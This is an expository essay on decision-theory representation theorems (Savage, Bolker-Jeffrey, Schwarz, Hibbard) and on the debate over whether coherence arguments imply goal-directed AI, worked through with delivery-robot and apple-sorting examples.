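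Two agents could agree on the probability of every event and the utility of every result and still rank the same instructions differently, because they would carry them out differently. The selection function explains this difference in ranking, which probabilities and utilities alone cannot. When a designer gives a system a short instruction, how the system would carry it out may matter more than the exact probabilities it assigns to events.

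### Are the states only a modeller's device?

A sceptic can object that theorists will unsurprisingly find states and outcomes that work if they may invent them after seeing the preferences. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021), in a later version of *Constructive Decision Theory*, cite a 2016 result by Grabiszewski that supports this objection. If a decision problem has finitely many states and outcomes, and the agent's preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy a monotonicity condition, then there is another set of states and outcomes in which the same preferences maximise expected utility. Blume and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the states and outcomes is what makes expected utility testable.

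The proofs by Bjorndahl and Halpern also support the sceptic. In the first, the theorist may use almost any probability that gives every atom some chance of being true at the start, then adjust the utilities to fit. In the second, each state includes a branching tree that records which results are closest after each step, and the proof gives all trees of a given depth equal probability. For plans of two steps about two facts, there are 4 × 24⁵ = 31,850,496 trees. It is implausible that the agent has considered them all and found them equally likely. These probabilities are not beliefs, so a designer would be mistaken to read them as the system's own estimates of risk.

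Blume and colleagues have two replies. First, their axioms restrict choices directly. An observer who finds an agent with the three preferences in the table above, but with primitive programs in place of outcomes, can reject the model without deciding what the states are. In most experiments, by contrast, a failure could mean either that the person does not maximise expected utility or that the experimenter has described the problem differently from how the person sees it. Second, they build the states from what the agent can choose and observe, so that the model stays close to the agent's own understanding.

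The second reply is persuasive about tests but not about outcomes. If a program branches on whether rain is forecast, that distinction is in the code whether or not a theorist examines it. But "the park path on a day with a dry forecast" is an outcome only because the proof requires one. Blume and colleagues accept this limit, writing that talk of beliefs and desires makes sense here only if something outside their theory justifies the choice of outcomes. A designer who already knows which results the system values could provide that justification, but would then face the stricter requirements of the theorem with fixed outcomes.

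The first reply depends on how many programs the agent compares. The robot that reads a forecast has nine programs, and a ranking of nine can easily violate cancellation. Without the forecast, it has three routes and no tests, so there is only one atom. Blume and colleagues prove that cancellation then requires only that the ranking be transitive and that each option be at least as good as itself. Any ranking of the three routes therefore satisfies cancellation and can be represented using a single state with probability 1 and utilities that are only ordinal.

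## The case for ranking propositions instead of acts

The theorems so far treat an act as something that turns states into outcomes. Jeffrey dropped the division between acts, states and outcomes. His agents rank *propositions*, which are things that can be true or false, as good or bad news. An agent's own acts are propositions too, so "it rains", "the parcel arrives late" and "the robot takes the park path" all belong to one set. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms and the main theorem in the 1960s, so the theory is named after both men.

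### Averages of propositions

We can think of a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. A *Boolean algebra* of propositions contains "not A" whenever it contains A, and "A or B" whenever it contains both A and B. The agent ranks everything in the algebra except the contradiction, which is true in no world.

Suppose the delivery robot gives rain a probability of 1/4. Whatever the weather, it also gives a probability of 1/2 to choosing the park path and 1/4 to choosing each of the other two routes.

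| Route and weather | Probability | Result | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| park path, dry | 6/16 | on time | 1 |
| park path, rain | 2/16 | damaged | 0 |
| arcade, dry | 3/16 | late | 1/2 |
| arcade, rain | 1/16 | late | 1/2 |
| cycle lane, dry | 3/16 | damaged | 0 |
| cycle lane, rain | 1/16 | on time | 1 |

If A and B cannot both be true, the utility of their disjunction is a weighted average:

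*U*(A or B) = [*P*(A) · *U*(A) + *P*(B) · *U*(B)] / [*P*(A) + *P*(B)].

This is the expected utility of the world, given that A or B is true. "The robot takes the park path" is the disjunction of the first two rows, so its utility is (6/16 × 1 + 2/16 × 0) / (8/16) = 3/4. "The robot takes the arcade" has a utility of 1/2. Their disjunction has a utility of (1/2 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3.

"The parcel arrives on time" is the disjunction of the first and last rows and has a utility of 1. The robot can therefore rank on-time arrival above late arrival without ranking an act that guarantees either.

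Bolker's theorem starts from the ranking and derives the numbers. The ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous, and must satisfy two further axioms, which Broome sets out as follows.

- **Averaging.** Let A and B be incompatible. If the agent prefers A to B, it ranks "A or B" strictly between them. If it is indifferent between A and B, it is also indifferent between each of them and "A or B".
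- **Impartiality.** Let A, B and C be pairwise incompatible, with A and B equally good and C better or worse. If "A or C" is exactly as good as "B or C", then "A or D" is exactly as good as "B or D" for every D that is incompatible with A and B.

Averaging resembles von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom but requires much less, because independence covers mixtures at any odds, while two propositions combine only at the odds given by their own probabilities.

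The Impartiality axiom relies on a test for whether two propositions are equally probable. The robot is indifferent between taking the arcade in the dry and taking it in the rain, since the parcel is late either way. Joining the dry arcade to "park path, dry" gives a utility of 5/6, while joining the rainy arcade to it gives 13/14. The dry arcade pulls the average further down towards 1/2, so it must be more probable. Joining them to "cycle lane, dry" instead gives 1/4 and 1/8, so the dry arcade again pulls the average further towards 1/2, this time upwards. The axiom requires that if two equally good propositions come out equally probable in one such comparison, they do so in all of them. Broome admits that this explanation already assumes expected utility, which is awkward for an axiom meant to justify it, but he points out that Savage's P4 has the same defect.

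If an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms and the algebra is suitable, there are a probability function *P* and a second function *V* such that the agent finds A at least as good as B exactly when *V*(A)/*P*(A) ≥ *V*(B)/*P*(B). The ratio *V*(A)/*P*(A) is the utility of A. Both functions are additive over incompatible propositions, but *V* can be negative.

### Coincidences instead of impossible powers

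Arriving on a dry day while it is raining is a contradiction, so the robot never has to rank it. Other acts are consistent but unavailable to the robot. For example, no route makes the parcel late in the rain and on time in the dry. The nearest proposition is "it rains and the parcel is late, or it is dry and the parcel is on time", which is true if the robot takes the arcade in the rain or the park path in the dry. This proposition has a utility of (1/16 × 1/2 + 6/16 × 1) / (7/16) = 13/14, whereas Savage's act would have a utility of 1/4 × 1/2 + 3/4 × 1 = 7/8.

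The two values differ because the act would give rain its full weight of 1/4, while the probability of rain is only 1/7 given that the proposition is true. This probability is lower because the robot is much more likely to be on the park path in the dry than in the arcade in the rain. The proposition describes how things might turn out, and the robot can evaluate it without imagining that it has the power to make it true.

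The same goes for Broome's gamble in which a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather. A person can consider the proposition that either the coin lands heads and the weather is fine, or it lands tails and the weather is bad. This would be a coincidence, and she can say whether she would welcome it without changing her beliefs about what causes weather. In a more everyday case from Bradley, a traveller may think that by taking the bus she can make it true that she arrives on time if traffic is light and late if it is heavy, but not the reverse. Jeffrey counts a proposition as an act only if the agent can make it true at will, so the reverse pattern is not an act for her.

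### Subjective naturalism

In the AI Alignment Forum post *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025) argue that this framework suits an agent that is itself part of the physical world. They require a model of such an agent to meet two conditions. Under *richness*, the model includes every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, even those about itself. Under *austerity*, it leaves out whatever the agent thinks impossible.

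They argue that Savage's theory fails both demands. It gives the agent no probabilities for its own acts, and it makes the agent rank acts that would require impossible powers. An agent inside its world has reason to form beliefs about its own behaviour. For example, the delivery robot deciding when to recharge needs to estimate which route it will take tomorrow and how much power that will use. In the Bolker-Jeffrey theory, this estimate is a probability like any other.

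Austerity still requires an agent to rank bizarre propositions if they are possible, so it excludes less than the examples from Herrmann and colleagues may suggest. One example is an act that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it does not. They say that a theorist can simply keep this out of the algebra, which is right about the agent's power to perform such an act. But if the agent thinks that rain with a war and dry weather with an alien attack are both possible, the algebra contains their disjunction, and the agent has to rank it.

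The two demands can also conflict. Averaging excludes propositions with probability zero, because joining one to A would leave A's utility unchanged. If the robot becomes certain that it will take the park path, "the robot takes the arcade" is removed from the algebra, and the robot can no longer compare the two. In the comments below the post, one of the three accepts that strict austerity rules out some counterfactuals and considers this an advantage. Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between two rooms, one of which contains $100, and learns after each choice what was in both. "I should have entered the other room" can then be a lesson about the next pair of rooms. This accounts for hindsight, but an agent comparing its routes before it sets out still has to be uncertain which one it will take.

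### Good news and good decisions

Once acts are propositions, an act can look good because of what it is evidence for. Broome illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma between twins who think alike. Each receives 5 if both act nicely and 1 if both act nastily. If only one acts nastily, she receives 7 and her twin receives nothing. Suppose you think there is a 90% chance that your twin will do as you do. "I act nicely" then has a utility of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and "I act nastily" has a utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. Yet you would gain by acting nastily whatever your twin did, and your choice has no effect on hers.

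Most people conclude that a self-interested twin should act nastily. Broome considers this a serious objection to the theory as a guide to decisions, but he defends it as a theory of value. You would be right to be pleased to learn that you were going to act nicely, because your twin probably would too.

Herrmann and colleagues instead separate the framework from the rule for choosing. *Evidential* decision theory selects the act that would be the best news, while *causal* decision theory adjusts the probabilities to reflect only what the act would bring about. Both rules can use the same algebra. The evidential rule had firmer foundations, however, because Bolker's theorem already supported it. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, described the lack of an adequate representation theorem as the causal theory's main foundational weakness.

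### What the algebra must contain

The robot's table has too few propositions for Bolker's theorem. The algebra must be *atomless*, which means that every proposition in it except the contradiction has a strictly more specific one that is also in the algebra and is not the contradiction. It must also be *complete*, which means that it contains the disjunction of any set of incompatible members, even an infinite one. (This is a third use of "complete", unrelated to complete preferences or complete option sets.)

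In *The Logic of Decision*, a talk in Jeffrey's honour, Bolker's (1998) standard example was a ranking of sets by the expected value of a function. For instance, we can rank regions on a map by average altitude. If we join two separate regions, the average altitude of the combined region lies between their two averages, and however small a region is, we can divide it again. If we ignore differences of zero area, the regions form a complete and atomless algebra.

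An atomless algebra has no final outcomes. Broome objects that in Savage's example of a swim with friends, the swimmer might get cramp and might then drown, so how good the swim is depends on how likely cramp and drowning are. In an atomless algebra, every possibility can be divided further in this way, so every utility depends partly on beliefs. The delivery robot would have to distinguish late deliveries by endless further details, such as the results of coin tosses.

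Even with all these propositions, the ranking does not determine the probabilities. Suppose a robot cares only whether its parcel arrives intact, and two theorists describe the robot as follows.

| Proposition | Probability (first) | Utility (first) | Probability (second) | Utility (second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the parcel arrives intact | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| the robot takes the park path | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/8 | 2/5 |
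| the parcel arrives intact or damaged | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| the parcel arrives damaged | 1/2 | −1 | 1/4 | −2 |

The second theorist has multiplied the probability of each proposition A by 1 + *c* · *U*(A) and divided its utility by the same factor, with *c* equal to 1/2. The ranking stays the same for any *c* that makes this factor positive for every proposition. For this robot, *c* can be any number between −1 and 1, so the theorist can give damage any probability strictly between 0 and 1.

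A gamble would distinguish the two descriptions. Suppose a fair coin could determine whether the parcel arrived intact or damaged. Under the first description, the toss would be worth 0, the same as leaving things as they are. Under the second, it would be worth (2/3 − 2)/2 = −2/3, so the robot should refuse it. Broome reports that Bolker and Jeffrey gave this kind of explanation for why their theory fixes probabilities only loosely. Other theories fix the numbers more tightly because they use preferences about gambles, including causally impossible ones.

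Theorists can recover a single probability function in at least two ways, but each has a drawback. Probabilities and utilities become unique, apart from the zero and unit of utility, if utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit. Savage's theory cannot allow unlimited utilities, because a gamble with a 1/2 chance of utility 2, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on would have infinite expected utility. Jeffrey's theory avoids this problem because nobody can assign those probabilities at will. But Broome finds it unclear what preferences would give unlimited utilities. Having no best or worst proposition is necessary but not sufficient. This method also cannot work for a robot whose best result is an intact parcel, because its utilities have an upper limit. A theorist could instead take as given the agent's judgements about which propositions are more probable, but then preferences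 would no longer be the only input.

Another remedy is to add conditional sentences such as "if it rains, the parcel arrives on time". *A representation theorem for a decision theory with conditionals* proves that a rational ranking of these sentences fixes the probabilities uniquely and the utilities up to a choice of zero and unit. However, "if it rains, the parcel is on time, and if it is dry, it is late" closely resembles one of Savage's acts, so it is hard to get Savage's unique probabilities while assuming as few acts as Jeffrey does. Bradley welcomes the resemblance because he thinks Jeffrey's conception of an act may miss something. His *A unified Bayesian decision theory* (2007) adds conditional possibilities to factual ones and derives the theories of Savage, Ramsey and Jeffrey as special cases.

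### Which propositions are options

In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) asks which propositions should count as an agent's options and finds that the obvious candidates fail. Suppose you see a shrub with blueberries on it, but you can't rule out that they are poisonous tutsan berries. You can eat a blueberry, but if the proposition "I eat a blueberry" counted as an option, its expected utility would leave out the risk of poison. So an option must not include anything the agent is unsure of.

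Even the proposition "I raise my arms" entails too much to be an option. Schwarz gives a small probability to being paralysed. The proposition rules this out, so it looks attractive for that reason alone, but wanting not to be paralysed is no reason to raise one's arms. On standard models of deliberation, an agent becomes certain of an option by choosing it, but Schwarz doubts that a decision can make anyone certain of an ordinary fact about the world.

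The options must also be specific enough to tell apart all the acts the agent could choose. Schwarz calls this condition *Cover* and illustrates it with an example of Jeffrey's. A marksman adjusts his aim to the wind and the quality of his rifle, in effect choosing among thousands of settings of his joints. "I shoot at the target" doesn't distinguish these settings, and he doesn't know which exact description of his joints fits the setting he chooses. Treating options as decisions or intentions doesn't help, since "I decide to shoot at the target" is just as vague.

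Jeffrey's second, less well-known proposal was that an option assigns probabilities to several propositions. For example, a robot's option might give probability 0.8 to moving left and 0.2 to staying put, because the floor might be slippery or a glass wall might block the way. Schwarz finds this attractive but asks where the probabilities come from. If the robot learns that the floor is probably wet, the probabilities might change to 0.5 each, and a fixed formula for setting them would be too inflexible to cover everything the robot could learn.

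Schwarz's solution is to give each motor command a "virtual" proposition, a tag in the domain of the robot's probability function. The tag does not describe the command or entail anything about the world. The robot becomes certain of the tag when it chooses the command, and learns from experience what tends to follow. For one tag, this might be movement to the left, which happens less often on wet floors. The tags are therefore distinct from one another without containing any facts the robot is uncertain about. He thinks we should model human decisions in the same way, with tags for whatever internal states control behaviour.

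This complicates the case for subjective naturalism. Predictions about the robot's movements are still ordinary propositions, as richness requires, but the options it chooses are not. Schwarz concludes that Jeffrey was not quite right to treat choices as ordinary facts about the natural world. Herrmann himself thinks the usual Bolker-Jeffrey framework needs additions to represent how an agent comes to see itself as controlling something.

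Schwarz's model also assumes that the agent can choose every option it considers. If a demon would strike you down as soon as you were about to decide to turn left, your tags would include one you could not choose. Schwarz sets such cases aside. In *Decision Theory Without Luminosity*, Isaacs and Levinstein instead treat mistakes about one's available acts as normal, and hold that agents can never be perfectly reliable at identifying what decision theory requires of them.

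The tags could also help users of Savage's theory. If the robot is certain what each command would lead to in each state, each tag determines one function from states to outcomes. Three commands then give at most three functions, which are exactly the robot's options.

### Whether the richness has only moved

The six combinations in the robot's table produce 2⁶ − 1 = 63 propositions, excluding the contradiction, which is seven times the number of conceivable acts. Only three of these propositions specify the robot's route and nothing else. If the robot adds a tag for each route and thinks that any command could lead to any combination, the count rises to 18 combinations and 262,143 propositions. An atomless algebra has infinitely many propositions. A critic could fairly say that the theory still needs a richness assumption, but about propositions instead of acts.

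Jeffrey's defenders can reply that the assumption is easier to accept for propositions than for acts, because agents routinely consider propositions they cannot make true. The robot can assign a probability to rain and prefer dry weather even though it can't stop the rain. Bolker's objection to Savage was about ranking things that the decision maker thinks cannot occur, so it doesn't apply to propositions that the decision maker thinks are possible but that aren't options.

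Ranking propositions answers the complaint that agents must rank impossible acts, but not the complaint that they must rank too many things, since no agent has considered infinitely many propositions. The sensible response is to require only that the agent's ranking could be extended to a suitable algebra of propositions. Bolker's axioms then limit how a robot may rank propositions about rain, late parcels and its own routes together, provided it has views about all of them.

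The averaging and impartiality axioms put almost no limit on how the robot ranks its options alone, because both compare propositions with their disjunctions. Schwarz proposes that no option should follow logically from another, which excludes "the robot takes the park path or the arcade" because it follows from "the robot takes the park path". If the robot ranks only its three routes, neither axiom applies, and any complete and transitive ranking is allowed.

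## The case that expected utility says little when options are few

Jeffrey's axioms and the cancellation axiom that Blume and colleagues use both let the delivery robot rank its three routes in any order. Sceptics conclude from cases like this that if an agent has few options, some combination of probabilities and utilities will fit almost anything it does, so we learn very little about the agent by finding one.

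This matters for a much-discussed argument that advanced AI will tend to be *goal-directed*, meaning that it reliably acts to make particular outcomes more likely. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes this argument, which rests on *coherence arguments*. These claim that an agent loses by its own standards if no utility function fits its choices, for instance because others can exploit it. Sceptics reply that a utility function will fit an agent whether or not it has anything we would call a goal.

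### Histories as outcomes

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, considers an agent that acts and observes in turn. Its *history* is the record of everything it has done and observed, such as "park path, dry, arcade, rain". The agent has no other information about what its actions lead to, so Hibbard treats histories as the most general kind of outcome.

Suppose the robot can take only the park path or the arcade, and then observes either rain or dry weather. If the chance of rain is 1/4, each action is a lottery over two of the four possible histories.

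| History | Probability if it takes the park path | Probability if it takes the arcade |
|---|---|---|
| park path, dry | 3/4 | 0 |
| park path, rain | 1/4 | 0 |
| arcade, dry | 0 | 3/4 |
| arcade, rain | 0 | 1/4 |

The two lotteries have no outcome in common, because every history includes the action that began it. This remains true if the robot runs for longer. Over two days there are 16 histories, eight beginning with the park path and eight with the arcade, and nothing that happens on the second day can change which action came first.

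The independence axiom concerns lotteries that share a part, such as the 0.9 chance of $1 million in Allais's *f* and *g*. When outcomes are histories, the robot's two actions share no outcomes, so choosing between them doesn't test the axiom.

Hibbard is interested in which axioms an agent needs in order to act at all. An agent with incomplete preferences may be unable to decide between two actions, and one with cyclic preferences may have no action it prefers to all the others. An agent that violates independence can still decide, at least if its outcomes are histories. He says an agent can also decide without continuity, because it needs to find the action it prefers, not the odds at which it would be indifferent.

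The argument applies to a choice between two different actions at one moment. It doesn't apply to a coin toss between them, which shares histories with both, or to a choice between whole plans that begin the same way.

### A utility function for any ranking

Hibbard adds that any complete and transitive ranking of countably many outcomes has a utility function. Histories are countable if the agent has finitely many actions and observations and each history is finite, since we can then number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. One standard construction sets each history's utility to the sum of 1/2ⁿ over all worse histories, where *n* is the worse history's number. A better history has a higher total because its sum includes every term in a worse history's sum, plus the term for the worse history itself. No total exceeds 1, even if there are infinitely many histories.

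If the robot's customers again resent lateness only on dry days, the robot might rank the four histories from best to worst as in the table below. The two utility columns come from the same construction, but with the histories numbered differently.

| History | First numbering | Utility | Second numbering | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| park path, dry | 1 | 7/16 | 2 | 11/16 |
| arcade, rain | 4 | 3/8 | 4 | 5/8 |
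| arcade, dry | 3 | 1/4 | 3 | 1/2 |
| park path, rain | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both columns put the histories in the right order. With the first column, the park path has an expected utility of 3/4 × 7/16 = 21/64, and the arcade has 3/4 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 3/8 = 18/64. With the second column, the park path has 33/64 and the arcade has 34/64. These utilities are only ordinal, so swapping two labels on the list changed the recommendation from the park path to the arcade.

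This is no problem for Hibbard, who is writing about how to design an agent. He says completeness and transitivity are enough "if we are satisfied to derive lottery preferences from outcome preferences". The designer picks one utility function, and the resulting ranking of actions automatically satisfies continuity and independence. Someone trying to describe an existing robot works in the opposite direction. They see which route it takes and look for utilities that fit, and here they will find some whichever route it takes.

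Hibbard adds that an agent that violates independence or continuity may change its decisions in unintuitive ways as its probabilities change. Suppose the robot takes the park path when the chance of rain is 1/4, the arcade when it is 1/2, and the park path again when it is 3/4. If the four histories keep the same utilities throughout, the park path's advantage over the arcade at 1/2 must be the average of its advantages at 1/4 and 3/4. The robot's choices then maximize expected utility only if it is indifferent between the routes in all three cases. So expected utility does constrain an agent with two actions if we observe it under several probabilities. But if the robot reads a forecast each morning and the forecast counts as an observation, the three mornings lead to different histories. Each history can have its own utility, so the same choices can maximize expected utility.

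### An agent that decides only once

A *policy* specifies what an agent does after each series of observations. Under *updateless decision theory*, an agent chooses the policy that looks best before it has observed anything, and then follows it. One objection raised in online debate about this theory is that the idea of coherence doesn't apply to such an agent, because coherence requires at least two decisions and the agent makes only one, in a single situation. Its later actions only carry that decision out.

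If the robot makes deliveries on two days, it has two options for the first day and, for the second, two options for each of the two kinds of weather it might have seen on the first. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 policies, and 28 pairs of policies. By choosing one, the robot shows at most that it finds this policy at least as good as each of the other seven. The remaining 21 comparisons are about what it would have chosen if somebody had ruled out its favourite just before it decided, and that never happens. Whichever policy it picks is also the unique best under a utility function that gives 1 to the histories in which the robot follows that policy and 0 to all others.

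Someone who treats preferences as dispositions can reply that the robot's program settles what it would choose from a shorter list, and that a developer can run the program on such a list. If the robot picks the first policy from a list of three but the second when the third is missing, no ranking without ties fits both choices. The theory's content therefore comes almost entirely from choices made in tests, not from the single decision the robot makes in its working life. The objection is right about what we can learn from that one decision, but it doesn't show that the agent has no further preferences.

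### Shah's argument

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, makes a sceptical argument that applies to every kind of agent. According to *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a forum reply to him, Shah reasons that all behaviour maximises some utility function but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so we cannot infer that a system is goal-directed from the fact that its behaviour maximises some utility function.

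The first premise holds even if we know what the system would do in every situation. Suppose a robot takes the park path if it rained the day before and the arcade if it was dry. If wet days tend to follow wet days, this is close to the worst way to deliver parcels. But we can score each history by the number of days the robot follows its rule. The robot then gets the highest possible score in any weather, and every policy that might depart from the rule has a lower expected score.

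If we know only what the robot actually did, it is even easier to find a utility function that fits. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that the agent could have a utility function that rates this history above all others. That covers even a robot whose motors are wired to a random number generator. If it twitches left, left and then right, its behavior is optimal under a utility function that ranks "left, left, right" first, though we could only have written that function down after seeing the twitches.

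Two 2024 papers take the same view. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* says that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour once it is applied to trajectories or histories of actions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* holds that coherence is uninformative unless the allowed utility functions are constrained.

Shah's critics mostly accept his logic. According to the forum reply, his argument is technically sound but overlooks a connection. On this view, every system may have a utility function, but only some systems are *usefully* modelled as maximising one, and those will look goal-directed. This is close to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we attribute goals and beliefs to a system because this helps us predict it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, finds the stance increasingly useful for AI agents and wants definitions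 of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure.

Grace answers Shah differently, arguing that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. AI Impacts likewise accepts that coherence is consistent with any behaviour, but expects that processes which make agents more coherent will rarely produce ones that just twitch. This is plausible, since if developers reward a robot for delivering parcels, training will remove the twitching. But it will do so because twitching delivers no parcels, and a robot that twitches in accordance with a utility function is as coherent as one that delivers. The prediction therefore depends on what the process selects for, which the theorems don't specify.

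### Requiring the utility function to be simple

One way to make "usefully" more exact is to allow only utility functions with a short description. If the robot chooses between two routes on each of 100 days, it can make 2¹⁰⁰ different series of choices. Once we fix its beliefs and a rule for breaking ties, each utility function leads to one series. There are fewer than 2⁵¹ descriptions of at most 50 binary digits, so utility functions that short can account for fewer than one in 560 trillion of the possible series. A robot that picks its route at random each day will almost certainly produce a series that none of them accounts for. We could still write a utility function for it, but the function would have to list the choices day by day, so it would be no more useful than the list itself.

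A chess engine is the opposite case. Levine uses it as an example of an agent that pursues checkmate by planning many moves ahead. From the very short description "checkmate is good" and the rules of the game, we can infer a great deal about how the engine will play in positions it has never met.

If we restrict ourselves to simple utility functions, we have to exclude the function that values every history equally, since it is as simple as any and permits all behaviour, or at least not count a function as explaining a choice that it ranks as merely tied for best. We must also fix the description language in advance, because otherwise a theorist could invent one with a single word for whatever the robot did.

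Requiring the utility function to be simple does not rule out all behaviour that seems to have no goal. A robot that twitches constantly maximises a utility function that assigns one point per twitch, which is about as simple as a utility function can be.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a 2022 result by Camara that an agent can compute rational choices in a reasonable time for certain simple classes of utility function but not for a large class of others. This limits what a designer can ask for. But restricting utility functions to those that are easy to maximise doesn't answer Shah's argument, because it would still allow the function that gives the robot a point for following its own rule, which the robot can maximise just by following the rule.

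### Requiring utility to depend on the state of the world

A different restriction rules out the constant twitcher. It lets utility depend on the condition the world ends up in, but not on what the agent did along the way. ("State" here means a snapshot of the world at one time, which is not the same as Savage's states.)

Suppose the robot spends each night in either an east or a west garage, and always prefers more charge in its battery. On Monday it returns by the park path with ten units of charge. It could reach the west garage without using any, but it uses one unit to reach the east garage. On Tuesday it returns by the arcade, again with ten units. This time it could reach the east garage without using any charge, but it uses one unit to reach the west garage.

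Monday's choice implies that the east garage with nine units is at least as good as the west garage with ten, and so better than the west garage with nine. Tuesday's choice implies the reverse. No utility function over garages and charge fits both choices. A function over histories can fit both, since the robot may prefer the east garage after the park path and the west garage after the arcade. The twitching robot fails in a similar way if twitching drains its battery and changes nothing else, because keeping still would have left it in a better state.

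The restriction's effect depends on what the state description includes. If the robot keeps a log of its routes and the description includes that log, Monday night and Tuesday night differ in more than garage and charge. Every history then ends in a different state, so the restriction excludes nothing. It has an effect only if the description leaves out most physical facts about the world and keeps a few features, which someone has to choose.

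The restriction also excludes some agents that we might want. A designer may forbid the robot to cut through private gardens. If the robot obeys, it will sometimes take a longer route and deliver the same parcel with less charge left, so a utility function over parcels and charge cannot explain its choice. Hibbard assigns utility to histories for this reason. A designer can then express an ethics of rules as a utility function by lowering the utility of a history according to how many rules the agent breaks in it and how serious they are. The same flexibility allows a utility function over histories to fit the twitching robot.

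### What it takes to predict a choice

Suppose we have watched the robot on two mornings. It took the park path when the forecast chance of rain was 20% and the arcade when it was 40%. Tomorrow the chance is 10%. If utility can depend on the whole history, one utility function that fits both choices assigns the highest utility to histories where the robot takes the park path tomorrow, and another assigns it to histories where the robot takes the arcade. Knowing that the robot maximises expected utility therefore gives us no reason to expect one route over the other.

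Suppose that only the parcel matters to the robot, that an on-time delivery is worth 1 and a damaged parcel 0 on every day, and that the robot believes the forecast. The park path is worth 0.8 on the first morning and 0.6 on the second, so the robot's choices imply that a late delivery is worth between 0.6 and 0.8. Tomorrow the park path will be worth 0.9, so the robot should take it. At a 50% chance of rain it should take the arcade, but at 30% we can't yet say which route it should take.

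All of this depends on assuming that a late parcel on Monday is the same outcome as a late parcel on Tuesday. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't supply this assumption, which must come from elsewhere, perhaps from what the designers rewarded or how the robot behaved in tests. For an agent with few options, the claim that some utility function fits is trivial. A forecast of what the agent will do next is only as reliable as the reasons for ruling out the other utility functions that fit.

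## What a learning agent's policies can span

Expected utility constrains an agent least when the agent chooses once between two actions, because the two actions have no histories in common. A learning agent acts on what it observes, so its options are policies. Different policies can lead to the same history, which gives the axioms something to constrain. But the policies may still not cover most of the prospects that a representation theorem ranks. We can count exactly how many they cover in a small example.

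### Two observations and two actions

A sorting machine sees either a ripe apple (o1) or an unripe one (o2), then packs it (x) or composts it (y). There are four histories: o1x, o1y, o2x and o2y. The machine is uncertain only about which apple it will see, so there are two states. An act assigns one of the four histories to each state, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 conceivable acts. The machine has four policies, each named with two letters, the first for what it does with a ripe apple and the second for an unripe one.

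No policy is a constant act. For example, an act that gave o1x in both states would have the machine pack a ripe apple when the apple in front of it was unripe. The other 11 missing acts involve the same kind of contradiction, so the machine can bring about every conceivable act that isn't contradictory.

Suppose half the apples are ripe, and the machine values o1x at 10, o1y at 0, o2x at 0 and o2y at 4.

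| Policy | Ripe apple | Unripe apple | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| xx | pack | pack | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 |
| xy | pack | compost | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 |
| yx | compost | pack | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0 |
| yy | compost | compost | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2 |

Other probabilities and utilities give exactly the same four values.

| Description | Probability of o1 | o1x | o1y | o2x | o2y |
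|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| second | 0.2 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| third | 0.5 | 0 | −10 | 10 | 14 |

The second description uses the same reweighting as state-dependent utility, which is possible here because no history can occur in both states. Any probability *P* between 0 and 1 fits if o1x is worth 5/*P* and o2y is worth 2/(1 − *P*).

The third description keeps the original probability but lowers the utility of both ripe-apple histories by 10 and raises that of both unripe-apple histories by 10. The machine would rather receive ripe apples on the first description and unripe ones on the third. An observer cannot tell from its choice of policy which description is right, because the machine has no influence over which apples arrive. So even an observer who knows the probabilities and the exact value the machine places on each policy cannot tell whether it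 prefers o1x to o2y.

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) describes a decision maker who can afford to carry out a policy in only one of two cities, and so has to choose between different states of the world, such as a healthier population and a sicker one. Such choices would reveal more about utility. The paper applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms to an even larger domain, in which an outcome also includes what would have happened under other decisions.

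### Where policies share histories

Policies xx and yx both lead to o2x if the apple is unripe, and xy and yy also match each other on unripe apples. By the sure-thing principle, the machine must therefore rank xx against yx the same way it ranks xy against yy. Similarly, it must rank xx against xy the same way it ranks yx against yy. Without ties there are 24 ways to rank four policies, and only 8 satisfy both conditions. In each of these 8, the worst policy does the opposite of the best one with both kinds of apple. If we allow ties, 17 of the 75 possible rankings satisfy both conditions.

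Suppose a machine ranks xx and yy above xy and yx because they treat all apples alike. No utility function over the four histories fits this ranking, whatever the probability of a ripe apple. One could fit only if each outcome also included what the machine would have done with the other kind of apple.

In longer runs, policies also leave out some acts that involve no contradiction. If the machine sorts two apples, and its handling of the first doesn't affect which comes second, there are four states, 16 histories and 16⁴ = 65,536 conceivable acts. Of these, 256 avoid contradiction, and only 64 of those are policies. The other 192 would require the machine to know what the second apple is like before handling the first.

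### The slice that random policies fill

A policy can also randomise, for instance by packing ripe apples with probability 0.7. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) give a formula for the resulting lottery over histories. The probability of a history is the product of two probabilities for each step: the probability that the environment produces the observation, given everything so far, and the probability that the policy then selects the action. The agent controls only the action probabilities.

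For the sorting machine, the probabilities of o1x and o1y must therefore add up to the probability of a ripe apple under every policy. The lotteries over the four histories form a tetrahedron with one history at each corner. Those that satisfy the equation form a flat slice through it, and the four deterministic policies are the slice's corners. If ripe and unripe apples are equally common, the slice is a square halfway between two opposite edges of the tetrahedron.

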